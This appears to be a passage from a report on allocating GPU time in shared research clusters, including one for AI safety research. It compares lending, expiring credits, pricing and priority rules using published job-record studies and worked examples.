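| A | 80 | 64 | 16 |
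| B | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 152 | 88 | 64 |

A shared queue can use all 64 spare GPUs for experiments and evaluations. If team C asks for its 32 back, the software frees them by stopping jobs on borrowed GPUs, starting with the lowest-priority ones. Among jobs of equal priority, it first stops those that started most recently, which usually have the least work to lose.

Runway reports that the system raised GPU utilisation, which in context seems to mean occupancy, by more than 20 percentage points. This is a company's account of its own system, with no comparison cluster. An employer can also require its staff to write programs that tolerate interruption, while a university or non-profit has less power over its users.

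Reclaiming lent GPUs also takes time. At Runway, 20 to 30 minutes can pass between the decision to stop a borrowed job and the start of the owner's job. This delay hardly matters to a team about to train for two weeks, but it is a nuisance for someone who wants to run a ten-minute test. An operator can keep a few GPUs out of the lending pool for such tests.

*DeepShare* proposes a similar system for universities and adds a way to decide who gets GPUs back first. For each group, the scheduler calculates:

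assurance = GPUs the group has under its quota / the smaller of its quota and its current request

A group with a quota of 20 GPUs that asks for 30 and has 10 scores 10/20 = 0.5. A group with the same quota scores 1 if it asks for only five and has all five. The scheduler serves the group with the lowest score first, and asking for more than the quota doesn't lower a group's score. When the researchers replayed old job records, average GPU utilisation reached about 71 per cent. We can't tell from that result what lending would achieve alone, because their system also predicted running times and let some jobs share a GPU.

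A gentler approach is to limit long jobs only when someone else is waiting. On the Hong Kong cluster, a 24-hour limit applies once any job has been queued for more than an hour. Xu and colleagues compare this to a library book a reader can keep renewing until somebody else reserves it.

### How much idle time is worth keeping

A cluster with no idle GPUs would have very long queues. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) explains this with a standard result from queueing theory. If ρ is the share of time the GPUs are busy and jobs arrive at random, the average wait grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). Going from 80 to 90 per cent busy halves the spare capacity and so roughly doubles the wait, and going from 90 to 95 per cent roughly doubles it again. A large pool of GPUs can run closer to full than a small one, because random peaks in demand are smaller relative to the pool's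 size.

Preemptible lending largely avoids this problem. If borrowed jobs always give way to the owners' jobs, the owners' waits depend mainly on their own demand and the time it takes to clear the GPUs. The groups with the strongest claim can then get GPUs fairly quickly even when the cluster is nearly full, and only the borrowers face the long and unpredictable waits.

Runway lends GPUs from its customer-facing service to researchers overnight, when demand can fall to less than half its daytime peak. Moving a node from one use to the other takes 20 to 60 minutes, so the company forecasts demand and moves GPUs in advance. It also keeps some nodes permanently for research, so a large training run doesn't have to stop every morning. A safety cluster is unlikely to have such a regular daily cycle, but a university might be able to lend it teaching machines at night or outside term.

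### Credits that expire

Some operators try to stop groups from hoarding time. DiRAC, the physics and astronomy service, awards computing credits that expire every quarter. According to Zachariadis and colleagues, it follows up when a small project uses less than 50 per cent of its time or a large one uses less than 80 per cent. A project's past use also affects its priority. The higher threshold for large projects makes sense because a large project that leaves a third of its award unused wastes far more time than a small one that does the same.

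Expiring credit suits steady work better than a single large run. Suppose the 64-GPU team received its 21,504 GPU-hours in four equal quarterly amounts of 5,376. If it spent the first quarter preparing data, it would lose that quarter's credit. It would also never have enough credit at once to run the job without a long break. The operator would need to issue the whole award in the quarter when the team was ready.

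Critics argue that expiry rules encourage waste. A group with 2,000 GPU-hours left in the week before they expire has an incentive to run even pointless jobs. Reviews of under-use create a similar incentive. If projects using less than 50 per cent of their allocation face review, one that has used 4,500 of its 10,000 GPU-hours can avoid it by running 500 GPU-hours of filler.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Garénaux and Bodin suggest that the end of allocation periods in October and April may have added to the high demand on Jean Zay. Their guess is plausible, but they had records for one week in October 2025 and one in March 2026, and did not compare these with the middle of an allocation period. Extra demand near the end of a period could also come from useful work that researchers had put off.

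Last-minute use does the most harm when every project's credits expire on the same day, because filler jobs, run only to use up credits, then compete with real experiments. An operator can give projects different expiry dates. It can also let a group return time early without harming its next application, so that the group is better off returning time than running filler. Reviews work better if reviewers ask why a project fell behind before taking away any of its GPU time.

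Checking whether jobs use their GPUs can catch the crudest filler. In August 2025, the University of Virginia began sending warnings when jobs didn't use their GPUs in the first three hours, according to UVA Research Computing's *User Notification and Enforcement* (2025). This wouldn't catch someone who reran an old experiment to use up credits. Most systems also charge for the GPUs a job occupies, whether or not it uses them well, which Zachariadis and colleagues say rewards users for requesting too much.

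### Prices and credits for users without money

Prices give users a reason to leave busy GPUs to people with more urgent work. *Cluster Partitions*, from the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, lists rates of 4.8 yuan per GPU-hour in a low-priority shared queue, 7.5 in an exclusive queue and 12 in an emergency queue. Researchers who can wait would pay 960 yuan for a 200 GPU-hour project in the shared queue, 60 per cent less than the 2,400 yuan it would cost in the emergency queue.

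Cash prices also favour groups with bigger grants, which would defeat much of the purpose of a safety cluster that lends its GPUs free to people who can't afford to rent them. But asking users how urgent their jobs are doesn't work well either. Zhao and colleagues warn that people will misstate their needs to get into the fastest queue, which then fills up while other queues sit empty.

One proposal is an exchange that involves no money. Every GPU would have a modest limit on its power use, and anyone who accepted a stricter limit would get more GPUs in return. Suppose two safety projects each have eight GPUs and need 2,400 GPU-hours of work. Project A's deadline is at the end of week one, and project B's is at the end of week two. Each can swap its eight GPUs for twelve that run at 85 per cent of normal speed, which do as much work as 10.2 ordinary ones.

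Both projects should accept, because both would finish sooner. The offer therefore doesn't show which one is more urgent, and the cluster has to supply eight extra GPUs. Project A would still complete only 10.2 × 24 × 7 = 1,714 GPU-hours before its deadline, up from 1,344. The exchange could save electricity, which was its main aim, but it can't move computing time from a quiet week to a busy one.

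An artificial currency can do that. Projects receive credits that they can spend on the cluster but can't buy with cash. In a simple version, each credit is good for one GPU-hour in a particular week, and projects can trade credits with each other. For example, project A could give project B all its credits for week two in return for B's credits for week one.

| | A's GPU-hours by its deadline | B's GPU-hours by its deadline |
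|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1,344 | 2,688 |
| A and B trade weeks | 2,688 | 2,688 |

Both projects now have the 2,400 GPU-hours they need in time. Project A also has little reason to exaggerate its urgency, because it gives up an hour next week for every extra hour it takes this week. The trade is riskier for Project B, which has to do all its work in the final week with almost no time to recover from a mistake, so B might reasonably ask for 1.1 credits back for each one it gives up.

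If both deadlines fall in week one, the projects have nothing to trade, because both want that week's hours and neither values week two. Each ends up with 1,344 GPU-hours. Credits could help researchers with different deadlines, but they don't add GPUs when a whole field submits its papers on the same day.

One solution is to trade time with another cluster. The American ACCESS programme gives researchers credits for time on a range of academic systems, and they can convert these credits between machines at rates based on performance tests. Zachariadis and colleagues note that a researcher can move to a different machine without applying again. A safety researcher whose own cluster was full before a deadline could then use a less busy one that mainly served another field.

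## Do large jobs or small jobs wait longer?

Job records from shared clusters mostly show large jobs waiting longer than small ones, but small jobs can wait longest when the operator protects large ones. None of these records come from a cluster that serves only safety research. An operator should know which users wait longest before lending or reserving GPUs. Supporters of reserved blocks think teams with large runs wait longest, because those runs need many GPUs at once, while critics worry more about small projects.

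### Two hours or two days at Princeton

Sheinberg and colleagues analysed ten days of activity on a Princeton research cluster of 319 GPUs in autumn 2024. During that time, 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs, about 95 per cent of which asked for a single GPU. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for jobs that asked for several GPUs.

We would expect multi-GPU jobs to wait longer, because they can't start until enough GPUs are free at the same time. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the sample contained only 343 multi-GPU jobs. Just seven of those ran on more than one node, so we can't infer from the study how long a 64-GPU run would have waited. The users were also unlike safety researchers. Chemists and chemical engineers held about 61 per cent of the GPU time, and computer scientists about 5 per cent.

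A shortage of GPUs only partly explains the waits. Compute utilisation averaged 29 per cent across the cluster, and half of all jobs averaged below 5 per cent. Most jobs held a whole GPU and left nearly all of it idle, and the scheduler couldn't give the unused part to other jobs.

Older records from US national supercomputers also show large jobs waiting longer. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) compares the average wait on each machine with an average weighted toward jobs that used more processor time. The weighted average was much higher on most machines. However, this measure combines size with length, so a long job on a few processors also counts as large.

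### Inaccurate time requests

At Princeton, users requested a time within a factor of two of the actual running time for only about a fifth of jobs. This weakens backfill, because the scheduler uses requested times to fit jobs into gaps.

The other four-fifths seem to include the jobs that reached their time limit, about a third of the total. The time requested for those jobs matched the time they used, so the scheduler had accurate information. Some, such as interactive sessions and programs that save checkpoints until the scheduler stops them, were meant to run to the limit. That leaves about 46 per cent of jobs that requested more than twice the time they used.

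Users request more time than they need because they fear losing their work at the time limit, and replacing their requests with software forecasts doesn't remove this risk. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) explains that if forecasts are too short as often as they are too long, using them as time limits could stop nearly half of all jobs before they finish. Its method therefore adds a safety margin, which it adjusts using each user's earlier jobs.

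Small jobs have the least accurate requests. In *TARE*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked jobs on three American supercomputers by how much computing they used. In the smallest tenth, the typical request was wrong by a factor of six on one machine and more than 100 on another. In the largest tenth, which used over 80 per cent of the computing, it was wrong by a factor of two or less. The French data are similar. In *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset*, the median completed job used about 10 per cent of its requested time, but the figure rises above 20 per cent when longer jobs are given more weight.

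A small safety project could shorten its waits by timing a few test runs and using the results to request less time. Across a whole cluster, the gains may be modest. In a replay of old job records, Xiao and colleagues used software forecasts for most jobs and users' own time requests for the largest, which cut average waits by up to about 8 per cent compared with forecasts alone. They also cite earlier research in which overestimates sometimes helped, partly because cautious requests keep the scheduler from reserving GPUs for times when they won't be free.

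Asking for less time doesn't always mean a shorter wait, either. *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022) describes a model that predicts waits on ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer. For a 16-node job on a typical Tuesday morning, the predicted wait rose sharply once the request reached four hours. But for a 32-node job, a four-hour request had a much longer predicted wait than one for eight or twelve hours. A user who saw that forecast would have reason to ask for more time than the job needed.

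### Why the smallest jobs waited longest at Acme

The main exception to the usual pattern is Acme, a datacentre at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two of its clusters, Seren and Kalos, which had 4,704 A100s between them. Evaluation jobs waited longest, although they were the smallest and shortest. On Kalos, they made up 92.9 per cent of jobs and used 0.8 per cent of GPU time, while pretraining (training a language model from scratch) made up 3.2 per cent of jobs and used 94 per cent of GPU time.

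The researchers say evaluations waited a long time because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining and ran evaluations at low priority on the rest. They add that developers usually submitted evaluations in batches, which could cause long waits even without a reservation.

Suppose a researcher submits 320 one-GPU evaluations of 15 minutes each to the imaginary cluster of 80 GPUs, and nobody else is using it. The first 80 start at once, the next 80 start after 15 minutes, and so on, so the average wait is 22.5 minutes. If the operator has reserved 64 GPUs, the evaluations have only 16 to share and the average wait rises to 142.5 minutes, about six times as long. A single evaluation submitted alone would start immediately in both cases, because the wait comes from submitting so many at once.

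Batches of jobs cause most of the long waits on Jean Zay, the French national supercomputer. Garénaux and Bodin looked for batches, meaning groups of matching jobs that one user had submitted within five minutes. A job's wait depended closely on its place in its batch. Removing 100 large batches from the October 2025 records and 165 from the March 2026 records eliminated roughly half of the jobs and most of the long waits. The delays reset too quickly between batches for fair share to explain them, so Jean Zay probably has a separate limit on bulk submissions.

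With those batches removed, smaller jobs mostly waited less. On the H100s in October, jobs that started within 45 seconds used an average of 48 processor cores, or half a node. Jobs that waited longer averaged 149 cores, about one and a half nodes. The difference wasn't statistically significant on the older V100s in March.

A comparison with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, also supports the view that the reservation mattered at Acme. *Characterization of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers four clusters there. Each group had its own nodes, and the scheduler started the group's jobs in the order they arrived, without preemption or priority for large jobs. The Acme researchers cite this study among earlier reports that larger jobs wait longer. But SenseTime's records date from 2020 and cover different work, so the reservation is only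 one of several differences.

The reservation probably explains why pretraining jobs started sooner than evaluations at Acme, but the published results don't separate its effect from those of low priority and batching. The Acme records are public, so someone could check whether evaluations submitted individually also waited longer than pretraining jobs. If they did, batching couldn't be the main cause.

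A shared safety cluster would also differ from Acme's because one team would get the reserved block while other teams waited. At Acme, one laboratory did both the pretraining and the evaluations, so it could decide that faster training was worth slower tests.

Some of that waiting is avoidable. In one coding evaluation that the Acme researchers examined, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 per cent of the time. Checking the programs the model wrote took another 19 per cent, and the GPU sat idle during the checks. The laboratory changed how it loaded models and moved the checking off the GPUs, and sets of evaluations then finished up to 1.8 times as fast. A safety cluster could offer its users similar tools without changing anyone's priority.

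### Does high utilisation make large jobs more valuable?

An operator might favour large jobs because they appear to waste less. The clearest figures come from SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) analysed a project that had exclusive use of the cluster to adapt language models for medical use.

| Nodes per job | Median GPU utilisation | Share of time below 20% utilisation |
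|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 75.9% |
| 17 to 32 | 98.4% | 1.1% |

These figures don't show that the large jobs were worth more. A training run on wrongly prepared data keeps GPUs as busy as a good one. On SAKURAONE, 73.5 per cent of GPU time went to jobs that users later cancelled. Konishi and colleagues consider this mostly good practice, because users set a high maximum length and stopped each run once it had converged or become unproductive. But the GPUs would have been just as busy if users had let those runs continue.

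The small jobs included preparing data and evaluating models, which often depend more on ordinary processors and storage than on GPUs. The large runs would have been of little use without this work. The idle time also wasted little GPU time overall, because single-node jobs used only 1.8 per cent of the total. Even if their GPUs had done nothing, the loss would have been smaller than that from a 2 per cent slowdown across the cluster. One project had the cluster to itself, so there was almost no queue, and the study provides no evidence on whether large or small jobs wait longer.

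The usual measure of utilisation is misleading because it ignores how much of the GPU is busy. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) defines the nvidia-smi reading as the percentage of time when at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, is active, so an A100 with only one of its 108 processing units busy can show 100 per cent. A program that uses 27 units half the time gives a reading of 50 per cent, but on average only 12.5 per cent of the GPU's units are active.

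Sheinberg and colleagues confirmed the problem by running an endless loop on different numbers of processing units. In their own study, they measured the units' activity directly, so their figure of 29 per cent is more informative than the usual reading. At Acme, the median usual reading was 97 per cent on Seren and 99 per cent on Kalos, while the median activity of the processing units was about 40 per cent on both.

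Utilization readings can be especially misleading for jobs that run across many nodes, because GPUs waiting for each other still count as busy. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a training job that had locked up while the reading stayed at 100 per cent on all but one of the GPUs. Power use was a better guide, at about 190 watts per GPU instead of the usual 940 to 1,040.

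SAKURAONE's 98.4 per cent probably comes from the usual reading too. A training benchmark on 32 of the cluster's nodes reached 38.3 per cent of the GPUs' peak arithmetic speed. The benchmark was a different job, but it gives some idea of how far a high reading can be from full use of the hardware.

### Large runs that never reach the queue

Job records also leave out the jobs people would have submitted if the queue had been shorter. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that long waits may encourage users to ask for one GPU instead of several, which could be a sensible choice.

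Suppose a job could use n GPUs and would take t hours on them. If extra GPUs speed it up perfectly, it would take n × t hours on one. With a wait of w₁ for one GPU and wₙ for several, the user gets the result sooner on one GPU if:

t < (wₙ − w₁) / (n − 1)

At Princeton, the two median waits differed by about 46 hours.

| GPUs the job could use | One GPU is faster if the run on several would take less than |
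|---|---|
| 2 | 46 hours |
| 4 | 15 hours |
| 8 | 7 hours |

For example, a ten-hour fine-tuning run on four GPUs would finish 58 hours after submission. On one GPU, it would finish after 42 hours if the model fits in that GPU's memory. The records would then show a one-GPU job with a two-hour wait, but not that the researcher wanted four GPUs.

The imaginary 64-GPU team doesn't have this option, because its run would take almost two and a half years on one GPU. If the team expects never to get 64 GPUs, it will probably drop the experiment or look for another cluster. The job records would then show no demand for large runs, and an operator could wrongly conclude that nobody needs a reserved block.

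In *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing*, Chen, Poon and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 scientists, engineers and staff who worked with a US national supercomputing centre. They found that users adapted their work to the scheduler, but they didn't measure how many jobs became smaller as a result.

Researchers' stated needs also differ from what users request at Princeton. Participants in the workshop behind *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* expected many AI researchers to need four to eight GPUs. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 17 per cent of respondents reported training models with under a billion parameters from scratch. Queues may not explain all of the difference, because a researcher can use four GPUs by running four separate jobs. Half of the Princeton jobs also barely used one GPU, so many users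 would have had little use for more. There is probably hidden demand for large runs, but nobody knows how much.

It also makes the benefits of extra hardware hard to predict. The 2018 analysis of US supercomputers estimated that many of them could have started 95 per cent of queued jobs immediately if they had been only 10 to 20 per cent larger. That assumes projects were not awarded more computing time. If shorter waits encouraged researchers to submit runs they had been holding back, the queue would partly fill up again.

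### Measuring a cluster before and after a change

The best way to settle the question would be to change the rules on one cluster and compare waits for each size of job before and after. George Washington University came fairly close when it stopped giving every job a whole node and let users request only the processors, memory and GPUs they needed (MacLachlan, Creech and colleagues, 2026, *Operational Strategies for Non-Disruptive Scheduling Transitions in Production HPC Systems*). After the change, the median wait for GPU jobs fell from 81 minutes to 3.4.

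That improvement covers only jobs that used the new kind of request. During the 90-day transition, about 30 per cent of GPU jobs still used the old kind, and their median wait rose to 344 minutes. The mix of jobs also changed, and users who switched early may have had jobs that were easier to schedule. Most importantly, MacLachlan and colleagues don't separate waits by job size. Letting small jobs share nodes could leave fewer nodes completely empty, so large jobs might wait longer even as the median falls.

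A better study would also record the requests that users abandon. *Why do Users Kill HPC Jobs?* (2018) provides a rare count from a university cluster, where users cancelled 13,369 of 649,542 jobs (about 2 per cent) while the jobs were still queued. The count doesn't separate users who gave up waiting from those who found a mistake, and it omits anyone who never submitted a job.

A safety cluster could fill some of these gaps by asking users why they cancelled jobs, and by adding an optional question to the submission form about how many GPUs they would have requested if the cluster were empty. It could ask rejected applicants and former users the same question once a year. If the operator then introduced reserved blocks, it could use the answers to check whether more of the people who wanted large runs were submitting them, and the job records to measure how much longer small projects waited.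 At Princeton's rate of seven multi-node jobs in ten days, collecting 100 would take nearly five months before the change and another five after it.

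## How much does changing the scheduling rule achieve?

How much a new scheduling rule can achieve depends mostly on how busy the cluster is. Rules matter most on clusters that fill up at times and later catch up. If most GPUs are idle, nearly every job starts immediately under any rule. If users keep asking for more than the cluster can supply, no rule can clear the queue. Suppose the imaginary cluster has 80 GPUs and its users submit enough work to keep 100 busy around the clock. The backlog then grows by 480 GPU-hours a day, and the rule only determines whose jobs are in it.

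Job records from Jean Zay illustrate how load affects waiting times. Garénaux and Bodin found that, on one group of its GPUs in October, occupancy averaged 61 per cent when jobs that started within 45 seconds arrived, and 89 per cent when jobs that waited longer arrived.

### Replaying job records

Operators can't easily try several rules on a live cluster under identical conditions, so researchers replay old job records. The records list when each job arrived, what it requested and how long it ran. A program submits the same jobs to a simulated cluster at the same times, starts them in the order the rule sets and calculates how long each one waits, then repeats this with another rule. The main weakness is that the simulation leaves out how users react to delays. Someone facing a long wait might ask for fewer GPUs or give up.

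Zachariadis and colleagues ran replays like this for *FAIR-Compute*. No British operator released job records in time, so they used records from June 2022 to May 2023 from Anvil, a supercomputer at Purdue University in the US. Its jobs ran mainly on CPUs, so the results are only indirect evidence about GPU clusters. Anvil was also lightly loaded, so to test the rules under heavier demand, the researchers grouped its jobs by features such as size and running time, drew artificial jobs from those groups and added them at quiet times.

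They compared each rule with a full-information benchmark, a schedule computed by a solver that knew in advance when every job would arrive and how long it would run. The solver looked for the start times that maximised the sum, over all jobs, of:

value of the job − (cost per minute of waiting × minutes waited)

If every job eventually finishes, the total value is the same in any order, so this amounts to minimising waits, with more weight on jobs where delay does more harm. The benchmark is a very good schedule that no real scheduler could plan, but it may not be the best possible one, because the solver stopped before proving that it was.

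### Quiet months and busy periods

In the table below, slowdown is the time from a job's submission to its completion, divided by its running time. A job that starts immediately has a slowdown of 1.

| Rule | Average wait, real record | Slowdown, real record | Average wait, busy period | Slowdown, busy period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-come | 4.4 min | 1.53 | 112.7 min | 4.11 |
| Size-based | 2.3 min | 1.11 | 81.1 min | 1.86 |
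| Tuned weights | not given | not given | 82.8 min | 2.05 |
| Full-information benchmark | 2.3 min | 1.11 | 83.5 min | 1.76 |

On the real record, about 25 per cent of the simulated cluster was in use under every rule, because users asked for no more. Even the worst rule, which put service class first, gave an average wait of only 5.3 minutes, so neither a better rule nor more hardware could have helped much.

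In the busy period, switching from first-come order to the size-based rule cut the average wait by 28 per cent and the average slowdown by more than half. It also reduced the gap in slowdown between the best- and worst-served accounts from 102 to 17. But occupancy fell slightly, from 75.5 to 73.7 per cent.

We can roughly compare this with buying hardware by using the earlier queueing result, in which waits grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). At 75.5 per cent occupancy, an operator would need about 15 per cent more capacity, or 12 more GPUs on a cluster of 80, to cut waits by 28 per cent. This estimate is crude because the result assumes a steady flow of random arrivals, and the simulation covered a short busy period.

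Zachariadis and colleagues don't say which sizes their size-based rule favours. Slurm's size factor can favour either large or small jobs, and SchedMD also describes a setting that divides a job's size by its time limit. The results suggest the simulated rule favoured small or short jobs, because starting those first is the usual way to lower average slowdown. An operator who weighted size heavily but kept Slurm's default, which favours large jobs, might get the opposite result.

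The order in which jobs run can greatly change the average wait. Suppose a ten-hour job that needs all 80 GPUs arrives together with ten single-GPU jobs of 15 minutes each. The average wait is about nine hours if the large job goes first and under two minutes if the small ones do, although running the small ones first leaves 70 GPUs idle for 15 minutes. But if small jobs kept arriving, the large one might never start, and the average wait would still look excellent.

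The differences among the three best schedules in the busy period are too small to mean much. Each figure comes from one simulated period, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

They conclude that operators should tune the schedulers they have before replacing them, since simple rules came close to the benchmark. But in another of their experiments, the average wait was 222 minutes under the practical scheduler and 89.5 under the benchmark. When they shortened the running times of a fifth of the jobs in that experiment, the practical scheduler's average wait fell to 195 minutes. It fell to 173 when they kept the original job order fixed, so re-ranking the queue lost some of the benefit.

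### Priority weights as policy

A program found the tuned rule in the table by trying many combinations of Slurm's priority weights. It kept those that no other combination beat on every measure. Zachariadis and colleagues report four of them.

| What the setting does best | Occupancy | Average wait | Average slowdown | Gap between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy and fairness | 87.4% | 379.5 min | 13.32 | 552.1 |
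| Waiting time | 87.1% | 342.2 min | 8.57 | 565.0 |
| Balance | 86.9% | 358.0 min | 8.22 | 561.5 |
| Slowdown | 86.5% | 354.8 min | 8.19 | 561.6 |

No setting was best on every measure, so choosing between them is a policy decision. On the imaginary cluster, moving from the last setting to the first would put about 240 more GPU-hours to use every fortnight, enough for one small project, but would raise average slowdown by 63 per cent. An operator who cares about quick tests would probably reject that change, while one with a long list of projects that can wait might accept it.

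At least one account fared very badly under each of the four settings. A gap of more than 550 means that the worst-off account's jobs took, on average, over 550 times as long to finish as to run. At that rate, a one-minute test would take more than nine hours. If that account belonged to a small safety team, the operator could not detect the problem from the cluster's average.

The exact figures depend heavily on the workload. The setting with the shortest waits gave 342 minutes here but 82.8 minutes in the comparison with first-come order. The researchers also ran searches that each optimised a single measure, and the one for waiting time found nothing better than 966 minutes. Either that search used data from a busier period or it missed much better settings. An operator would need to repeat the search on its own records before relying on the weights.

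### Large and small jobs on a GPU cluster

A study of a real GPU cluster provides better evidence on whether a rule treats large and small jobs fairly. In *Kant*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three queue rules on 8,000 identical GPUs used mainly to train language models. The researchers work for ZTE, the Chinese telecoms company that makes the Kant scheduler. Jobs ranged from 1 to 2,048 GPUs, with most requesting eight or fewer, and the researchers recorded the average wait for each size.

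Under strict first-come order, a job that couldn't start held up every job behind it. A second, looser rule let smaller jobs go ahead whenever they fitted. The third rule did too, but if the job at the front had waited beyond a set limit, the scheduler could stop those smaller jobs to free GPUs for it. Zeng and colleagues call the third rule backfill, although Slurm's backfill doesn't stop running jobs.

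The looser rule filled more of the cluster but made jobs of 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs wait much longer. The rule with preemption raised median occupancy by about 3.6 per cent over strict first-come order and hardly changed waits. On a cluster of 80 GPUs, that is equivalent to adding about three. The comparison suggests that an operator can let small jobs go ahead without long delays for large ones, provided the small jobs can tolerate interruption. But the company was testing its own product, and it is unclear whether all three rules were tested on the same jobs.

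When the scheduler packed small jobs onto nodes that were already partly full, average waits fell for jobs of every size, and the share of partly filled nodes fell from 8.5 per cent to below 1 per cent. On the imaginary cluster, packing the three small jobs that blocked the 64-GPU run onto one node would leave nine nodes free.

Poor placement can cause long waits even when many GPUs are free. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 10,365 GPUs at Alibaba where, in October 2024, the median wait for eight-GPU tasks was 4.8 hours, although only 74 per cent of the A100s were assigned on average. The paper attributes this partly to a scheduler that put each task on the first node where it fitted. It reports that a new scheduler raised the share of assigned GPUs by 14.5 per cent and cut queueing times for interruptible tasks by 44 per cent. The new scheduler also forecast demand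 and changed how much capacity interruptible tasks could use, so better placement was only part of the improvement.

Raising a job's priority as it waits can also protect large jobs, but only if the credit for waiting can outweigh everything else. Mamirov (2025) simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs in *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*. A rule that favoured jobs needing the fewest GPUs left 156 jobs waiting more than half an hour. One that included a credit for waiting left only 12. Its score was:

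score = 1/(1 + hours remaining) × waiting credit × 1/(1 + GPUs/4)

The waiting credit can never exceed 2, so the imaginary 64-GPU run of 14 days can score at most about 0.00035. A new ten-hour job on one GPU scores 0.073, about 200 times as much. If such jobs kept arriving, the large run would never start. Mamirov's results don't separate waits by job size, and only 5 per cent of the simulated jobs asked for 16 GPUs or more, so this problem would be easy to miss. Slurm adds its waiting credit instead of multiplying by it, so an operator can make the credit large enough to outweigh other factors.

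### When a shorter wait loses value

Average waits don't show whether results arrived in time to be useful. Zachariadis and colleagues tested for this using 500 jobs, each with a deadline and an assumed scientific value.

| Schedule | Jobs on time | Average wait | Average slowdown | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information benchmark | 500 | 1,055 min | 1.61 | 61.4% |
| First-come | 341 | 557 min | 47.04 | 82.4% |
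| First-come with priority for deadlines | 340 | 563 min | 46.72 | 81.9% |
| First-come with priority for value | 339 | 562 min | 46.33 | 82.0% |

The benchmark kept all 2,388 units of assumed value. The practical rules kept between 1,552 and 1,612, or about two-thirds, although their average waits were half as long as the benchmark's and they kept the cluster fuller. An operator who looked only at waits and occupancy would have picked a schedule that kept less value.

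One node of the imaginary cluster shows how this can happen. At midnight, users submit eight single-GPU jobs that take 24 hours each and are due in two days. At 4 a.m., someone submits a 15-minute test that needs all eight GPUs and is due at 5 a.m. Under first-come order, the long jobs start immediately, and the test waits 20 hours and misses its deadline. A scheduler with advance notice of the test would leave the node idle until 4 a.m., run the test and then start the long jobs. Every job would meet its deadline and average slowdown would fall from 9.9 to 1.2, but the average wait would rise from 2.2 to 3.8 hours.

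A real scheduler couldn't predict the test, but it could get almost the same result by preempting the long jobs for 15 minutes, if they had saved checkpoints.

Zachariadis and colleagues use the experiment to argue for schedulers that take scientific value into account. The results support this less clearly than the paper suggests, because the practical rules that prioritized deadlines or value did no better than first-come order. Much of the benchmark's advantage may have come from using information about which jobs would arrive later. Testing a benchmark that used this information but not the jobs' value would help separate the effect of foresight from the effect of considering value.

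The size of the loss also depends on the values and deadlines, which the researchers invented. All 500 jobs could finish on time, which may not be possible when a whole field is working towards the same conference deadline. The researchers used only 500 jobs to keep the problem small enough for the solver, and they ran this experiment only once, like the others.

### Why users exaggerate urgency

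On a real cluster, information about urgency would have to come from the users. Suppose the operator asks labs to rate each job from 1 to 10 and starts the highest-rated job first. Lab A has an urgent test and answers 10, while lab B has a routine job that deserves a 3. B goes second if it answers honestly, but if it also answers 10, it has an even chance of going first and faces no penalty for exaggerating. Once every lab works this out, all the ratings are 10 and the operator can't use them to tell which jobs are urgent. Even honest labs may disagree about what a 7 means, as Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*.

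Because of this problem, Zachariadis and colleagues recommend only a pilot of value-based priority, with tests of both honest and strategic users. They estimate the pilot would take 18 months and cost about £230,000.

As with tradable credits, labs have less reason to exaggerate if calling one job urgent makes it harder to call the next one urgent. In the system that Lin and colleagues propose for ten labs, each lab reports how many of its waiting jobs are among the most valuable tenth of the jobs it typically has. The scheduler picks at random among the labs that report at least one. It also tracks how much each lab's reports reduce every other lab's expected turns, and a lab that reduces another's by too much has to report zero for a while. Each lab compares its jobs only with its own typical jobs, so nobody has to decide whether one lab's work matters more than another's.

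Lin and colleagues prove that an honest lab is guaranteed close to the best share that any rule could promise every lab, even if all the other labs conspire against it. If jobs are worthless unless they start at once, that share is about 65 per cent of the value the lab would get from running its best tenth of jobs without delay. It approaches 100 per cent as jobs stay useful for longer. The proof assumes that the cluster runs one job at a time and that all jobs take equally long, so it doesn't cover a 64-GPU run competing with small projects.

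Users can also misstate how many GPUs they need. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies rules under which groups that have lent GPUs get priority in reclaiming that time. It proves that no such rule can treat all groups alike, waste nothing and ensure that nobody gains by misreporting demand. An operator who promises lenders priority must therefore accept some inefficiency or risk of false requests.

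Google uses prices to discourage teams from exaggerating how urgent their jobs are. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal market in which teams receive a regular income of credits and bid for chips, so a team that treats every job as urgent soon runs short of credits. The system adjusts the price about once a minute until demand matches supply. Each team gets the number of chips it asked for or the number its bid can buy, whichever is smaller.

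Occupancy averaged 93 per cent in a pool that used prices to allocate chips and 75 per cent in a similar-sized pool with fixed shares. These are Google's own figures, and the pools may have served teams with different needs. Some of the gain came from letting teams use chips that fixed shares would have left idle, which can be done without prices.

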